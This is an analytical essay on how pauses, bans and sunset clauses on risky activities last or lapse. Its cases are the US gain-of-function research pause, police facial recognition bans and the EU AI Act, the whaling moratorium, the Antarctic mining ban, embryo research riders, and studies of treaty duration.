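After the two earlier pauses, the work resumed under new rules. This pause will end in a ban on the most dangerous category of research. The ban has no end date, but the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition of such research.

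But publishing the policy did not end the suspension, although the 2025 order had implied it might. Officials also required that agencies issue detailed guidance and that the review board exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that every project NIH had flagged would stay paused until both conditions were met. The board was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, though another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days, which would run to mid-January 2027.

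In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed the guidance as pending and the projects as paused. The board does not appear to have been announced either. By then the affected scientists had been waiting about sixteen months. The suspension continues if officials do nothing. Grants last only a few years and laboratory staff find other jobs, so a long enough pause can end a project that the government never decided to ban.

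### Control through funding

The United States has no overarching laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties. A federal programme controls who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, but the Congressional Research Service notes that privately funded research otherwise generally falls outside federal policy. The 2014 and 2025 pauses worked through grants because presidents could change grant terms without asking Congress. A company with its own money could ignore both pauses, just as private fertility clinics carried on when the federal government refused to fund embryo research.

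The 2026 policy also works through federal funding, but it covers more research. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must now screen all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it. It must report privately funded gain-of-function work to the government each year, but the policy only "strongly" encourages it to stop that work. Institutions with no federal funding need not report anything, although ignoring the policy might count against them if they apply for federal funding later.

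Universities are under considerable pressure to comply, because an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life-sciences grants, and few could afford that. A wealthy company or foundation is under much less pressure. Trump's 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research done without federal money and to propose any laws the strategy needed. More than eight months after that deadline, the new policy included only a plan for such research to be explored by a working group.

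Withdrawing money from laboratories abroad has another drawback. American taxpayers no longer pay for dangerous experiments in China, but China still can, and the NIH gives up whatever right it had to ask what a laboratory was doing. That right may have been of little use, since the Wuhan institute did not hand over laboratory records that the NIH requested after the pandemic began.

### Which experiments are dangerous?

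The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, which made it fairly easy to apply but left out every other pathogen. The 2025 order instead covered any infectious agent or toxin if the research sought or achieved one of the seven outcomes and "could result in significant societal consequences". Many routine studies of drug resistance could fit one of the outcomes, so whether the order covers them depends almost entirely on the second condition. Experts disagree about when research meets that condition, and a scientist has to judge it before knowing how the experiment will turn out.

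The suspensions of July 2025 show how such a definition can be both too broad and too narrow. The Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted at least 22 that involved tuberculosis. Scientists pointed out in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that tuberculosis, though serious, spreads slowly and can be treated. Some other suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. Even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list.

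The list included almost no virology projects. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of the field, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu met the definition. He accused the NIH staff responsible for virology of failing to report them. The agency's leaders also blamed staff. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said that employees at its infectious-disease institute had identified the potentially dangerous projects but then "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding for themselves which were really dangerous. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list.

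Memoli flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension, according to the Treatment Action Group. In September 2026, 虎嗅网 still put the number of paused projects at 40. These figures are hard to reconcile with any consistent reading of the definition. Staff who used their judgement could leave out risky work, but leaders could also stop harmless work by overruling them.

The replacement policy helps a little more by counting research as potentially dangerous only if experts expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but very unlikely. But its drafting makes matters worse elsewhere. One passage allows potentially dangerous research after review, while another requires a safety plan that is not a plan for carrying out such research. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive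 to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous results can also lose federal funding for up to five years. A cautious researcher may therefore avoid borderline work, including work that the board would have approved. Gronvall, who had welcomed much of the 2024 policy, thinks its successor is meant to have a chilling effect.

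Dropping the list of agents lets the rule cover new ones, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. But whether research violates that treaty depends on its purpose, which the scientist normally knows. A gain-of-function rule depends on what an experiment might produce, and that is often what the scientist is trying to find out.

Someone therefore has to judge each case, and the policy improves on the 2017 arrangement for doing so. Its review board can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have certified as harmless, and it must publish an annual report. The board is less independent than its title, the "independent third-party review body", suggests, because the funding agencies will set it up and it can only make recommendations to them. A bill in Congress, the Risky Research Review Act, would instead create a review board by law within the executive branch.

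### The scientists' case and the reply

Many microbiologists think the pauses have endangered public health. After the 2025 suspensions, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued in a letter that the affected research already received close scrutiny and that stopping it would hold back treatments and diagnostic tests. ASM (2026) also objected to the replacement policy because it expects the policy's broad categories to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for better facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

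The main reply, which Lipsitch has made for years, is that this kind of research could lead to a pandemic. He cautiously supported the 2025 order for that reason, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Better training makes accidents rarer but cannot rule them out, and a single accident with a highly transmissible virus might be enough to start a pandemic. Most of the people who would suffer live nowhere near the laboratory and never agreed to the risk.

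That reply is persuasive for a small number of experiments on viruses that might spread easily between people, but it does little to justify suspending basic research on tuberculosis, which already kills more than a million people a year. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed parts of the 2025 order but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

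Neither side has reliable numbers to support its case. During the 2014 pause, officials commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits. The consultants could compare some experiments with others, but they had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate how likely any experiment was to cause a pandemic. The government lifted the pause because it had a new procedure for reviewing proposals. Whether the benefits justified the risks remained unsettled, and by 2025 scientists and officials were arguing about it again.

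## Police facial recognition: local bans and pauses on an AI technology

Many governments have banned or paused the use of facial recognition, an AI technology. Starting in 2019, several American cities and states barred their police from using it, usually with no end date. Virginia and New Orleans lifted their bans in 2022, within two years of adopting them. California's three-year moratorium on one use expired in 2023, and no law replaced it.

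Police usually start with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. Software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares it with a database of images, such as arrest photographs, and lists the closest matches. Live facial recognition instead scans everyone who passes a camera and alerts police when a face resembles one on a watchlist.

Opponents had two main objections. The first was that the software makes mistakes, especially with women, young people and people of colour, which can put innocent people in jail. *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, on the campaign site Ban the Scan, links to an April 2026 American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests. The second was that police could use the software to follow people wherever they went. More accurate software weakens the first objection but strengthens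 the second, so people who agreed on a ban in 2019 could later disagree about whether the reason for it still applied.

### The first bans

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to bar its police and other departments from using facial recognition or information obtained with it. The ordinance was so broad that it covered city-issued iPhones, which unlock by recognising their user's face, and supervisors had to amend it that December.

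Other cities followed, including Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon. Portland also restricted private businesses' use of the technology. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (January 2021) examined 17 of these bans, some of which had large gaps. Boston's police, for example, may not request a facial recognition search but may use evidence from one that another agency ran on its own initiative.

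### California's moratorium

In October 2019 California's governor signed AB 1215, which banned police from using facial recognition with body cameras. Anyone could sue an agency or officer that broke the rule. A sunset clause in the text, reproduced by Vote Smart, would repeal the law on 1 January 2023.

Police gave up little by complying. Axon, the best-known maker of body cameras, had already declined to add facial recognition to them, citing the potential for inaccuracy and abuse. The law did not cover images from other sources, so detectives could still run facial recognition on footage from a shop's security camera.

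In 2022 Steven Bradford, a state senator, tried to make the moratorium permanent. At the last minute he settled for a three-year extension, but his bill fell two votes short, according to Voice of San Diego. The moratorium then "quietly ended", according to Biometric Update's *California skeptic of facial recognition use by cops now sees an opportunity*. Phil Ting, the legislator who had introduced the moratorium, then proposed letting police use the technology with body cameras in investigations. A rival bill would have restored the moratorium, but neither bill became law.

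California therefore went from a prohibition to no state rule. The moratorium lasted its full term but fails the purpose test, because legislators did not use the three years to decide what should come next. A committee analysis of the rival bill, published by the California Assembly after the moratorium had expired, still called the technology "far from perfect". Neither side could win a majority, so the restriction ended under the default rule.

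### How Virginia and New Orleans reversed their bans

Virginia's 2021 law stopped local and campus police, but not the state police, from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. The law passed with bipartisan support and had no end date, but lawmakers voted to replace it eight months after it took effect, as Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported. The replacement became law in April 2022.

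By then Virginia had a new Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, and a Republican majority in the lower house, but the change of party doesn't fully explain the reversal. *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (Security Industry Association, 2022) reports that 39 Democrats voted in favour, including every member of the Legislative Black Caucus in the state senate.

Claims of better accuracy helped supporters win those votes, and the new law turned the claims into a requirement. Police may use only software that has scored at least 98 per cent "true positives" in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and that shows minimal differences between demographic groups. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because a true-positive rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. It does not measure how often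 the software suggests an innocent person when the suspect is not there, which is how many wrongful arrests begin. The law also requires the score on only "one or more datasets" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2022), and clear photographs are much easier to match than blurred security footage. The ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), a joint letter with other groups, argued against relying on vendors' test data and opposed any police use in principle.

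New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, after its police department admitted hiding its use from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation. Killings then rose by 67 per cent over two years, compared with the previous two, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). The police superintendent asked the council to lift the ban, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell called the technology a "force multiplying tool". In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use it to investigate 39 listed crimes. Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022) reported that police would need a judge's approval.

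The council acted without evidence that the technology would reduce violence. The ACLU of Louisiana claims in *ACLU Louisiana Issues Statement After New Orleans City Council Reverses Surveillance* that the police and the ordinance's sponsors admitted this. Supporters could reply that solving murders is worthwhile even if it does not lower the murder rate. Although pressure over violence helped end the ban, the council did not restore it when killings in the city fell sharply in 2023 and 2024.

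Reuters also reported that companies that develop the software were lobbying more. The Security Industry Association argued that sweeping bans had unexpected drawbacks. In *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement* (2022), it pointed out that four months after Portland's ban took full effect, the mayor was asking the public and other agencies for help identifying suspects.

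Crime and lobbying cannot be the whole explanation, since killings also rose in Portland and Minneapolis, and both cities kept their bans. Virginia's governor and New Orleans's mayor also wanted the police to have the technology. A ban with no end date then gave opponents of facial recognition little protection, because an ordinary majority could repeal it. The Biological Weapons Convention is also formally easy to leave, but a government that left would have to explain itself to 188 other governments. A city council answers mainly to its own voters, who in 2022 were worried about crime.

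To lift the two bans, supporters of the technology had to win a vote, and they accepted conditions to get it. Virginia's police must publish details of their use every year, and the law ordered an official review, which the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services (2025) delivered in November 2025. California's moratorium on using the technology with body cameras expired on a set date, so supporters did not have to offer any safeguards. Two states are too few to prove a rule, but here the ban that lawmakers repealed after a year led to more regulation than the moratorium that ran its full term.

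### Evasion

Police in cities that kept their bans could ask police elsewhere to run a search. The Washington Post found that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, did so repeatedly. San Francisco police had requested at least five searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. They later admitted to six violations and blamed most of them on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. Slashdot's *Police Found Ways to Use Facial Recognition Tech* quotes the Post's finding that Austin police had received the results of at least 13 searches since the city's 2020 ban, some apparently successful.

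Officers could also get a result without asking for one. In an earlier San Francisco case, police circulated a bulletin with a suspect's picture, and a regional intelligence centre that received it ran the search (Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches*). San Francisco's ordinance exempts information that the police receive without requesting it, so whether such a bulletin breaks the rule depends on whether the sender hoped a recipient would run a search. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said "Police are using it but not saying they are using it," and thought the practice gave officers plausible deniability (Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*).

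Even so, the known evasion is small. New York City's police, who face no such ban, ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019, by Ban the Scan's count. Their force is many times larger than San Francisco's, but not thousands of times larger. Unless hidden searches were very common, the bans greatly reduced how often police used the technology, which is better evidence of effect than we have for most restrictions.

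New Orleans shows that the milder rules that replace a ban can be just as hard to enforce. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, has more than 200 facial recognition cameras in the city. It sent police live alerts when the cameras identified people on its lists, although the city's 2022 ordinance allowed only searches in specific violent crime cases. When this became public, the council considered legalising live use, according to EPIC's *Project Dystopia*.

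San Francisco voters also loosened controls on police surveillance technology in March 2024 by approving Proposition E. *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* (Kennedy, 2024) describes the measure as covering face-scanning cameras. If that is right, little of the original ban would remain. In November 2026, Ban the Scan still cited San Francisco, along with Boston, Portland and Minneapolis, as a city that had passed a ban.

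### The company pauses of 2020

Three large technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. They made different promises:

- IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software.
- Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, Rekognition, and hoped that Congress would use the year to write rules.
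- Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until the country had a national law on the technology "grounded in human rights".

Congress had passed no such law as Amazon's one-year moratorium neared its end, and in May 2021 the company extended it until further notice. The pause thus lost its end date, the opposite of what happened in California. Amazon could extend it without a vote, and resuming sales would have brought back the criticism that led to the pause.

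The promises cost the companies little, because police were a small part of their business. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI also kept selling the technology to police. In January 2021 Miami's police used Clearview's software to look for people who had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol.

A company can also reinterpret its own promise or drop it. In 2023 IBM won a contract for a British government biometrics system that includes facial recognition. The system is a purpose-built product, which IBM's 2020 statement did not clearly rule out. Axon began testing facial recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025. In a 2023 bill (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), California legislators had cited both companies' restraint as a sign of growing agreement that the technology was too dangerous for police to use.

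### The European Union's prohibition

The widest prohibition is in the EU's AI Act. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted a total ban on biometric identification in public spaces, while several governments wanted more freedom for their police, according to Magenta (2026), in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*. The compromise, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places unless it is "strictly necessary" for one of these purposes:

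- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases, and a member state must first pass its own law allowing the exceptions to the ban. New Orleans adopted a similar combination of listed crimes and outside approval when it gave up its ban. By including exceptions from the start, the EU gave police less reason to demand repeal but also gave governments a legal way to install the cameras.

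The ban covers only the use of live facial recognition, so a company may still sell it to police. Other prohibitions in the same article also forbid companies to sell the systems they cover, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The ban also does not cover searches that police run later on recorded images. The AI Act regulates those searches as high-risk instead.

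The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which left the ban on live facial recognition and its exceptions unchanged. It added prohibitions on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. But it delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems, which include software for searching recorded images, until December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission must also keep the list of prohibited practices under review.

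Italy's interior ministry suspended a facial recognition system for football stadiums in 2025 after the national data protection authority challenged it (IrpiMedia, 2026). The government then drafted a decree to give police a legal basis for using the technology. One article largely repeated the exceptions to the AI Act's ban. Another would have let police collect the biometric data of everyone passing through squares, stadiums or public events and keep it for seven days in case a crime occurred.

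The government argued that collecting faces and identifying them were separate steps, and that identification would happen only after a crime. This argument fits the Act's wording better than its purpose. The Act defines "real-time" identification as capturing, comparing and identifying without significant delay, so a system that records every face on Monday and searches the recordings on Thursday may fall outside the ban. Critics could answer that the Act also prohibits building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of CCTV footage. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said the decree risked allowing mass collection "contrary to the spirit of European legislation".

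In late July a Commission spokesperson reminded Italy that the Act contained "a clear prohibition". The government approved the decree on 4 August with some changes, which Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) attributes to the EU's intervention. The draft approved in August required police to delete anything they captured without authorisation, but it included an exception without precisely defining its scope, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition government decree*. The final version took effect on 30 September and allows live identification with judicial authorisation (NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026)). By 1 October Italy had begun using the technology, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates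 risk* (2026).

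## Restrictions that outlast their planned end: whaling, Antarctic mining and embryo research

California's moratorium on facial recognition with police body cameras ended in 2023 because neither side could win a vote. If the default had been to continue it, the same deadlock would have kept it in place. The International Whaling Commission's pause on commercial whaling is still in force more than three decades after its planned review, because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. The American ban on federal funding for embryo research is an annual rider that Congress has renewed since 1996.

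### Commercial whaling

The three-quarters rule applies because the commission imposed the pause by changing the Schedule, a set of detailed rules attached to the 1946 whaling convention. Most of its other decisions need only a simple majority of the members voting, according to the convention text on Overheid.nl. Opponents of whaling won a three-quarters majority in 1982, with only seven countries voting against them, and supporters of whaling have needed the same majority to lift the pause ever since.

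The commission had only to "consider" other catch limits in the promised review. Its scientists designed a cautious formula for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take from each stock. The commission accepted the formula in 1994 but never put it into the Schedule. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, had resigned in 1993 in protest at the delay.

The main whaling countries could not lift the moratorium, so they found ways around it. Norway used the simplest way, which was to object. A member can opt out of a change to the Schedule by objecting within a set period, and the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists objections from Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its fishing fleet's access to American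 waters. Norway and Russia have kept their objections, so the moratorium does not bind them, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote in 1983 not to object to the moratorium. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium, which amounted to a late objection. Many members thought this was against the rules. According to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002), the commission agreed by 19 votes to 18 that Iceland was a member. A majority of one was thus enough to admit a country that the moratorium did not bind, although lifting the moratorium would have taken three-quarters of the votes. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

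Japan kept hunting under an article of the convention that lets governments issue permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. In September 2018 Japan asked the commission to set commercial catch limits for some species, but the proposal lost by 27 votes to 41. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but it gave up its Antarctic hunt and whaled only in its own waters.

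Even with these exits, whaling stayed far below its old level. Hunters killed roughly 24,000 whales in the two decades after 1985, compared with more than 60,000 a year in the early 1960s. The moratorium does not explain the whole decline, because catches had already fallen a long way by 1982.

It is also unclear how much the three-quarters rule has helped the moratorium survive. In 2006, after several small states friendly to Japan had joined, the commission voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the moratorium "no longer necessary". The resolution had no legal effect, but under a simple-majority rule the same votes could have ended the moratorium. Some governments might have voted differently, however, if more had been at stake. By 2018 most members who voted wanted to keep the moratorium anyway. The rule probably did more to discourage compromise. In 2010 members discussed a ten-year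 deal in which the whaling countries would reduce their catches and the commission would accept the remaining whaling. The talks failed, and opponents of whaling had little reason to regret it, since the moratorium continued without a deal.

### What happens to the Antarctic mining ban in 2048

In 1988, after six years of talks, governments agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict conditions. The convention could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim there joined, and in 1989 Australia and France refused.

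Two years later the same group of governments adopted a ban instead, in the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*. Article 7 reads, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited" (University of Oslo text). The protocol took effect in 1998.

The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date. The belief that it ends in 2048 comes from a clause that changes the amendment procedure after fifty years. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception. *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, from the same agency, reports that the treaty's members passed a resolution reaffirming the ban in 2016, after noting that many people wrongly thought it would expire.

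Until 2048, changing the protocol takes the agreement of every Consultative Party, meaning every country with a vote in Antarctic decisions, according to an official note on Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*. From 2048 the procedure has several steps:

- Any Consultative Party may ask for a conference to review the protocol. If none asks, the ban continues as before.
- The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority that includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991.
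- The amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the 1991 group.
- An amendment lifting the mining ban must also come with a binding legal regime that settles whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

Under the ratification rule, any of the 26 can still block mining after 2048 by doing nothing. *Introducing the Protocol*, published by ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, therefore describes a change in 2048 as very unlikely.

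Members can leave the protocol in only one way, which the United States insisted on in 1991. If a conference adopts an amendment to lift the ban and the amendment has not taken effect within three years, any member may give two years' notice and leave. A country that wanted to mine would have to win the conference vote and then wait at least five years. That is much harder than leaving the Biological Weapons Convention, which takes three months.

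Nobody has yet had a strong reason to mine Antarctica, since ice covers almost all of the continent and minerals are cheaper to extract nearly anywhere else. The exception for research could also cause trouble, because a geological survey looks much the same whether its purpose is science or prospecting. The main difference is that scientists must announce their expeditions in advance and share what they find.

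### Embryo research and the missing board

American limits on funding embryo research began without anyone voting for them. Federal regulations from the 1970s required an ethics board to review every application for money to study in vitro fertilisation. In 1979 the board concluded that such research was acceptable in principle. The government disbanded it in 1980, before it had approved a single application, which created what the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation, calls a de facto moratorium. The regulations still required the board's approval, and there was no board to give it. (The pathogen projects suspended in 2025 were in a similar position in November 2026, waiting for a review board that officials had not announced.)

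Congress removed the requirement in 1993, and the NIH asked a panel of 19 experts what it should fund. In September 1994 the panel recommended funding some research, including research on embryos created for the purpose in limited circumstances. An advisory committee voted nine to none to accept the report on 2 December, according to the Congressional Research Service. Within hours President Bill Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos, according to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*.

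Republicans, who had just won both houses of Congress, went further. The Dickey–Wicker Amendment, named after two Republican congressmen, became law in January 1996 as a rider on a spending bill. It bars federal money for creating embryos for research, and for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" beyond what the rules allow for fetuses. Congress has renewed it every year since. *Sherley v. Sebelius*, an article on a lawsuit over stem cell funding, notes that the wording changed little.

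Each year's spending bill starts from the previous year's text, so the rider stays unless someone proposes to remove it and wins, even though its yearly expiry favours researchers on paper. As with the newer rider on embryo editing, few members of Congress want that fight, and a president is unlikely to veto a large spending bill over one paragraph. In March 2009 Barack Obama signed a spending law containing the rider in the same week that he ordered an end to earlier limits on stem cell funding, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green pointed out in *Congressional Activity on hESC Research*.

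A narrow interpretation of the rider also helped it last. In 1999 government lawyers concluded that it did not cover research on stem cells already taken from embryos with private money, because the cells were not embryos. Opponents challenged this reading in court and briefly stopped the funding in 2010, but lost on appeal. Scientists could therefore get federal grants for much of the work they cared about most, so they had less reason to campaign for repeal.

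### How the same majority can win or lose

To distinguish the default rule from the voting threshold, suppose a body has 100 members, who all vote. In one case 60 of them want to keep a restriction, and in the other only 40 do.

| If the vote fails, the restriction | Votes needed | Supporters needed to keep it | With 60 supporters | With 40 supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continues | 51 to repeal | 50 | Kept | Lost |
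| continues | 75 to repeal | 26 | Kept | Kept |
| lapses | 51 to renew | 51 | Kept | Lost |
| lapses | 75 to renew | 75 | Lost | Lost |

How much support a restriction needs to survive depends on whether it continues or lapses by default. If a decision takes a share *q* of the votes, a restriction that lapses by default needs *q* to be renewed, while one that continues survives with any support above 1 − *q*. At a three-quarters threshold the two differ by 50 percentage points, so 60 supporters out of 100 voters cannot renew a restriction that lapses, but 40 can keep one that continues. At a simple majority the difference almost vanishes.

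The whaling commission's three-quarters rule has produced both results. Its catch limits for indigenous hunters used to run for a few years at a time, and fell to zero unless members renewed them. In May 2002 its scientists agreed that the bowhead whale stock could sustain the hunts in Alaska and in Chukotka, in the Russian Far East. A proposal to renew the limits won 32 votes to 11, or 74.4 per cent, and failed by one vote. Some of the countries that voted no wanted a concession for Japan's coastal whalers too. A special meeting that October approved the hunts. In 2006, 32 votes out of 65, or 49 per cent, would have been more than enough to keep the commercial moratorium, because lifting it also required three-quarters of the votes.

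In 2018 the commission changed the rules for indigenous hunts so that, from 2026, their catch limits renew automatically if the scientists advise that the catch will not harm the stock and the hunters do not ask for more.

Few lawmaking bodies have a formal three-quarters rule, but many have obstacles that work like one. An American federal law normally needs both houses of Congress, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Any of these can stop a repeal or a renewal. A city council has far fewer obstacles, which helps explain how quickly New Orleans dropped its facial recognition ban. The default matters most where acting is hard, which is part of the reason the American halt to nuclear testing, which began in 1992, outlasted the law behind it.

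### Why governments choose fixed terms

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has studied how governments decide the length of their agreements. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers judged what problems each agreement faced, and a separate group recorded its design, so that neither judgement would influence the other.

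In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) found that most of the 234 agreements sampled have an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. Seventy per cent have a withdrawal clause, and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a member set aside an obligation in particular circumstances. Only 13 have none of these three provisions, according to the book's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*. By that standard, a permanent prohibition with no exit is very unusual.

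Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a government making a five-year promise is often more serious than one making an unlimited promise. Sixty per cent of the agreements in her data involved serious uncertainty about future conditions. A government that cannot predict who will gain may refuse an unlimited deal, or sign one so vague that it requires little. It can accept demanding obligations for a fixed term because it will get a chance to renegotiate them.

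Her clearest example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected their production to grow. They could agree only because the deal was temporary. The members revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Although each agreement expired, the countries continued to cooperate for a quarter of a century.

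The statistical tests in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) support the argument. Governments choose fixed terms more often when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are burdensome. Another of Koremenos's papers, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), adds the condition that the parties must be able to learn something before the term ends. If results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, the parties learn little from experience and a renegotiation date is less useful.

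That paper's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. West Germany and Italy, among others, had been unwilling to give up nuclear weapons forever before they knew how the treaty would affect them. In 1995 the members made it permanent. The treaty let them choose only between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods, so expiry was not an option.

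Fixed terms may also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without fixed terms took twice as long to negotiate. Some of that difference may arise because harder subjects lead to both longer talks and permanent treaties.

These findings apply only partly to prohibitions. When a coffee agreement expired, nearly every member lost something and wanted a new one, but the whaling countries would have welcomed the end of the whaling moratorium in 1990. A fixed term on a prohibition gives the strongest bargaining position to those who want to resume the activity, because they need only wait. That may be why opponents of whaling, who already had the three-quarters majority they needed in 1982, offered a review and let the moratorium continue unless members voted to change it.

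### Whether sunset clauses lead to real reviews

A sunset clause is supposed to make lawmakers reconsider a rule and to put the burden of persuasion on those who want to keep it. It is also meant to make the rule easier to pass, because opponents know they will get a second chance. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested the second idea on 1,639 American adults. Each read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with public insurance. The proposals differed in whether they seemed liberal, conservative or neutral, and in whether they had no sunset, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

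Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were ordinary citizens, who may respond differently from legislators negotiating a text, and neither topic involved a dangerous technology. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a sunset clause will win over opponents.

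In Australia, reviews of temporary security powers had little effect on Parliament's decisions. In 2003 Parliament allowed the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, to compel people to answer questions and to detain them for up to a week. The opposition agreed only because the powers would expire after three years, following a review. Parliament then renewed them for ten years, although the reviewing committee had recommended five. In 2012 Bret Walker, the independent official who monitored security laws, found no situation in which the detention power was needed, and ASIO had never used it. Parliament extended the powers again in 2014, before the next review had taken place. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) counts six recommendations by Walker that would have limited the questioning power, and reports that Parliament adopted only one, which was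 narrow.

They conclude that the sunset clause only made the law palatable to the opposition. That judgement now looks slightly too harsh, because parliament abolished the detention power in 2020, eight years after Walker's report. Reviewers also had some influence over a separate set of counter-terrorism powers. In 2014 the government wanted to extend those powers by ten years but accepted a shorter extension on a committee's advice, according to the Parliament of Australia. Still, the reviews changed much less than the original promise of a "test run" suggested.

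Politicians who let a security power expire risk taking the blame for the next attack, while few voters will blame them for renewing it. They might renew a restriction on a dangerous technology for the same reason if the public is frightened. If the danger seems remote and an industry is lobbying against the restriction, they may find it safer to let it expire.

Some sunset clauses seem to work. Many American states schedule government boards and agencies to close unless the legislature renews them, typically every four to twelve years (Baugus and Bose 2015). Staff or auditors review each one beforehand. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, from the Archbridge Institute, a free-market think tank, finds economic gains mainly where the threat of expiry is credible. It recommends requiring a positive vote for renewal and forbidding automatic extensions. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, who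 studied temporary laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, thinks temporary legislation should be the default in certain policy areas, including some where governments are responding to newly recognised risks.

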